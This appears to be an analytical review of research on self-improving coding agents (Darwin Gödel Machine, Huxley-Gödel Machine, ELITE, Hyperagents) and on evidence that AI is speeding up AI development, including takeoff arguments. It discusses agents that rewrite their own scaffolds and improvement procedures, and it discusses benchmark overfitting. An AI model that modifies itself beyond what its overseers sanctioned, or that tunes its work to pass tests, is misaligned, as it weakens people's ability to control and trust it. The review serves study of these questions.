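ELITE checks only that a new agent's code compiles, keeps the required functions and can complete a simple tool call. It never runs the agent on a coding task. If the combined version fails these checks, ELITE keeps the parent. The table averages the results of three runs of each method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two systems used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search.

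| | Start | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Time for the search | – | 43 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Estimated cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other systems on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark they had used to choose agents, and did better on two benchmarks that none of them had used. It improved almost as much on Pro without running any of the tasks, which suggests that the other systems' gains there weren't mainly overfitting. But choosing agents by their Pro scores may have let through changes that helped on Pro and did harm elsewhere. In a single run of another variant, the system tested all seven versions on 30 Pro tasks and kept the best. That agent scored 91.7% on Pro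 but only 62.0% on Polyglot, lower than its starting score.

With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE trailed the Darwin Gödel Machine by more on Pro (45.6% against 50.0%) but again did better on the other two benchmarks.

Without the simple checks, the average score fell to 59.4% on Pro and 45.3% on Polyglot, both below the starting agent's scores. A model can apparently choose sensible changes by reading code, but it also makes mistakes that break the agent, and these accumulate unless something removes them.

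### What the gains consist of

Some changes give the agent a new tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent can view part of a file and replace a passage that occurs exactly once, much as AlphaEvolve's edits do. Other changes make better use of the model. The same agent retries if its patch is empty or alters only test files, and it can produce several solutions and have a model choose one. In an ELITE run, a new review step led an agent to delete 15,710 lines of leftover database files from a patch.

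A tool for small edits can reduce the computation an agent uses, but repeated attempts increase it. Zhang and colleagues found that better agents generally cost more per task, though some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones. Measuring what the new workflow adds would require giving the starting agent the same number of attempts. STOP limited the number of calls to the model, so its gains are clearer evidence of better use of those calls.

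The low starting point also matters. Zhang and colleagues chose to start with a minimal agent, and one round of editing can fix much of what such an agent lacks. In an ELITE run that Ren and colleagues traced, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four updates added only five points in total, and the score fell twice during them. Six of the seven versions built for the first update scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, so almost any sensible repair would have produced most of the gain.

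Liu and colleagues' tests with other models fit the same explanation. With the starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the lighter V4-Flash solved 50.0%. With the evolved scaffold, V4-Pro solved 75.0%. The starting scaffold had evidently kept V4-Pro from using abilities it already had.

Rewriting the scaffold achieves little when the scaffold isn't what limits performance. Robeyns and colleagues also tried their loop on competition mathematics and difficult science questions and saw only marginal gains. Their agent used the model o3-mini for reasoning. By itself, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on these tests, while the whole starting agent averaged 76%. They suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

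*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists final scores on SWE-bench Verified of 53% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and the sets of tasks differed.

On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the human-designed open-source agent OpenHands solved 51.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0%. The search had caught up with good human engineering but not passed it. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat Aider, a popular coding tool. However, Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task, while Aider's own leaderboard allows a second after the agent has seen the test results.

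Switching to a newer model has since raised the score more than the search did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's original scaffold solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, and two weeks of evolution raised this to 50.0%. Ren and colleagues later started ELITE from the same original scaffold, which solved 64.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026, before any evolution. The two experiments used different subsets of the benchmark, and newer models may have seen some of the solutions in training, but neither seems likely to explain the 44-point rise from 20.0%.

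To test whether these loops are still useful, it is better to start from a scaffold that people use, with a current model. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple human-made agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. The gain on Pro was seven more tasks out of 60, and they ran the experiment once.

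## Whether improvement feeds on itself

In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues traced, most of the gain came from the first update. If improvement fed on itself, later updates would tend to add more than earlier ones. But a percentage score can hide this pattern, because gains on any one test must eventually shrink even if the agent keeps getting better at improving itself.

### Three ways a loop can grow

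A hypothetical system starts with an ability of 100 on a scale with no upper limit, and its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points. The table shows three ways the later rounds could go.

| After round | Each gain is 30% smaller than the last | Every gain is 10% | Gains rise from 10% to 11%, 12.1% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 117 | 121 | 122 |
| 5 | 128 | 161 | 178 |
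| 10 | 132 | 259 | 436 |
| 20 | 133 | 673 | about 13,400 |

If each gain is 70% of the one before, gains of 10, 7, 4.9 and so on never total more than 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 points, however long the loop runs. A constant gain of 10% per round gives exponential growth. This already requires some feedback, because the system has to find larger improvements as it becomes more able. If the percentage rises, growth is faster than exponential. After two rounds the three systems are only about five points apart, so a short experiment can't distinguish between them.

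A compiler that makes programs faster can also be run on its own code. Yampolskiy (2015) suggests in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that this might make the compiler 20% faster the first time, 3% the second, and soon no faster at all. The compiler would end up about 24% faster, but it would have no more ways to speed up a program than it did at the start. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at getting better. Buying more memory doesn't count, though inventing a faster kind of memory would.

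### How luck can pass for progress

Suppose a loop produces 80 variants of an agent, none better than the original. Each has a 20% chance of solving any given task, and the system tests each one on 60 tasks. A typical variant solves 12, but the best of the 80 will solve about 20, or 33%, by luck alone.

The best score so far would rise to about 28% after ten variants and 33% after 80. On a graph, this would look like real progress with diminishing returns.

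Testing the winner on 60 new tasks would bring its expected score back down to 20%. Using 1,000 tasks per variant during the search would also help. The luckiest variant would then score about 23%, but the search would take almost 17 times as much computation.

Fresh tests show whether one agent has improved, but researchers have to repeat the whole search to learn whether the loop would produce another good agent. Zhou and colleagues also recommend comparing the updated agent with the original under matched conditions, such as the same number of attempts. A comparison with chance can also change the conclusion, as it did for BFF, where tuned random sampling found self-copying programs faster than interaction between programs did.

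### Whether good agents have good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that editing an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants.

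The measures that the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent use to choose parents had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 with the performance of an agent's best descendant. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. At 0.44, an agent's score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that performance.

The correlations may be low partly because of luck, which affects both an agent's score and the best score among its descendants, especially if it has many. They therefore don't prove that coding and self-improvement are separate skills, but they show that a single score is a poor guide to which agent to edit next.

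The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent X solved 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solved 8 of 20 and 7 of 20. Agent Y solved 4 of 10, but its children solved 13 of 20 and 12 of 20. X's family has solved 21 of 50 tasks, or 42%, and Y's has solved 29 of 50, or 58%. The system therefore tends to edit Y, although X itself scored higher. It chooses partly at random, so that agents from families with few results are sometimes edited too.

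This estimate predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the estimate so that it would not already include the answer. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 for the older measures.

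They then gave all three systems the same starting agent and a limit of 800 task evaluations.

| | Start | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours on Polyglot | – | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The Self-Improving Coding Agent also ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 evaluations. The saving in time is much larger, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

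A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. So the agent did become better at coding, although the gain on these new tasks was smaller.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system given the exact quality of each agent's best future descendant could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. It does not cover estimates based on past tests. The experiments did not measure whether later generations improved faster than earlier ones, as they would if the gains compounded.

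### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay the same.

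Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, hyperagents improved from 14% to 34%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had reached 38%. The editable procedure therefore gave no visible advantage in coding.

They also tried two tasks for which the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure was not designed: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot, the search used a walking task, and the final test required a reward function that would make it raise its body as high as possible.

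| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Full hyperagents clearly did better than those whose meta agent stayed fixed. Their lead over the hand-adapted system could be due to chance. The starting score of 0.0 exaggerates the gain on paper decisions, because the starting agent answered in the wrong format and part of the improvement came from fixing that.

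Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents by giving them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the meta agents of hyperagents developed on tasks involving papers and robots, then let each meta agent produce up to 50 new task agents. The table shows how much accuracy rose, depending on which parts came from the earlier runs.

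| Part carried over | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that a system can learn a better way to improve and use it on a different kind of task. The size of the gain is less informative, because the starting agent again scored zero for using the wrong format.

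The meta agents had added a record of every version's scores and a file of notes for later rounds. In one note, they observed that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, while version 64 was more balanced, and they proposed combining the two. They later noted that version 66 accepted too many papers, at 94%.

But the head start did not appear to compound in a longer experiment where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, systems that started with the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant. If a better improver led to ever larger gains, the gap should have widened. Instead, the systems that started from scratch nearly caught up, perhaps because they developed similar tools of their own.

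The test may also have had little room for further gains, since a human-designed grader scored only 0.670. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The dispute over open-ended self-improvement

Researchers argued about whether self-improvement compounds long before they could measure it. Skeptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall (2007) sets out the case for each side in *Self-improving AI*.

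The skeptics could point to half a century of learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled. EURISKO was a famous example, and Hall thought genetic programming had the same limit, because the search becomes too large as programs grow. A more general argument is that a system can learn quickly only if it favors some kinds of answers over others, but the more strongly it favors them, the fewer kinds of problems it can handle and the more easily it gets stuck.

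On the other side, Hall points to biological evolution, which faced the same growing search and should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity increases. His main example is science, where individuals have limited memories and lifespans and may cling to mistaken ideas, but the community keeps learning and builds tools that help it learn more. Hall argues that if a machine can match a human scientist, many such machines can do what the community does.

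Science is convincing evidence that progress can continue for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that progress feeds on itself, because the number of scientists has also grown. OpenAI (2026), in a report on AI as a scientific collaborator, cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI could supply the rapidly growing workforce that this pace requires, but each new researcher might still achieve less than the last.

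Hall expected any takeoff to be slow, partly because he thought it would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That part of his argument now looks wrong, since programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems could do well.

Yampolskiy discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if an AI can build a slightly more capable AI, which can build a more capable one in turn, the series eventually reaches an intelligence far beyond ours. Chalmers has to assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Without that assumption the argument fails, as in the first table, where every version is better than the last but the gains shrink and none ever gets past 134.

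Yampolskiy also collects arguments against unlimited self-improvement. One is a claimed proof that no program can make itself able to solve a problem it couldn't already solve. The reasoning is that if a program can write a new version that solves the problem, it could already solve the problem by writing and running that version. This holds only if running time doesn't matter. A blind search can in principle find any BF program, but nobody would say that it can already do everything those programs do.

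Another argument, by Matt Mahoney, is that a program gains very little information by rewriting itself without any input. Anyone can reconstruct its nth version from the original program and the number n, so the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits of information that the original lacked, apart from a fixed overhead. But a program can become much faster or more useful without containing more information. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that test their changes, because each test result brings in information from outside.

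Two of Yampolskiy's practical objections are harder to dismiss. A change may make a system better at chess and worse at poker, so it isn't always clear what counts as an improvement. Small errors that do no immediate harm can also build up over many versions until the system fails or misjudges its successors. Something similar happened in the ELITE experiments when Ren and colleagues removed the basic checks. With the checks in place it didn't happen, but the experiments covered only a few generations.

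### Research laboratories with people in the loop

Yampolskiy distinguishes direct self-improvement, in which a system makes all the changes itself, from indirect self-improvement, in which people and AI systems work together. AI companies now use indirect self-improvement on a large scale, and in 2026 some began to publish measurements.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success in October still depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

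These figures show that newer models are more useful for developing their successors, which compounding requires. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the latest models, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

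A laboratory can also hand a large share of its work to AI without speeding up. Suppose agents do a quarter of the research. Total output rises by a third if all of their work is extra, but stays the same if people would otherwise have done that work at the same speed.

Even a large speed-up in some tasks can have a modest effect overall. If AI makes half of a project ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists tasks that are hard to automate and a shortage of computing power as possible limits of this kind.

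OpenAI's own results fit this pattern. Its agents' success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but its measure of overall model capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimated for the earlier trend.

Choosing and pursuing new ideas may be one of the harder parts of research to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned the most ambitious ones within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging.

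### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and compared the recent pace of progress with that of an earlier period. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason.

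METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence. A person can also do some tasks 12 times as fast without the company's models improving nearly that quickly.

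This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development. It is still uncertain, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

A doubling of the pace could be a single step to a new steady rate or the start of a continuing acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that data from publicly released models alone could fit a single step when Mythos arrived, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. METR also found that AI's contribution was growing over time, as expected if improvement compounds. But the internal models he relies on finished training between July and October 2026, a short period from which to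 judge a trend. If improvement is compounding, later measurements should show the pace rising again, even when the number of researchers and the growth of computing power stay the same.
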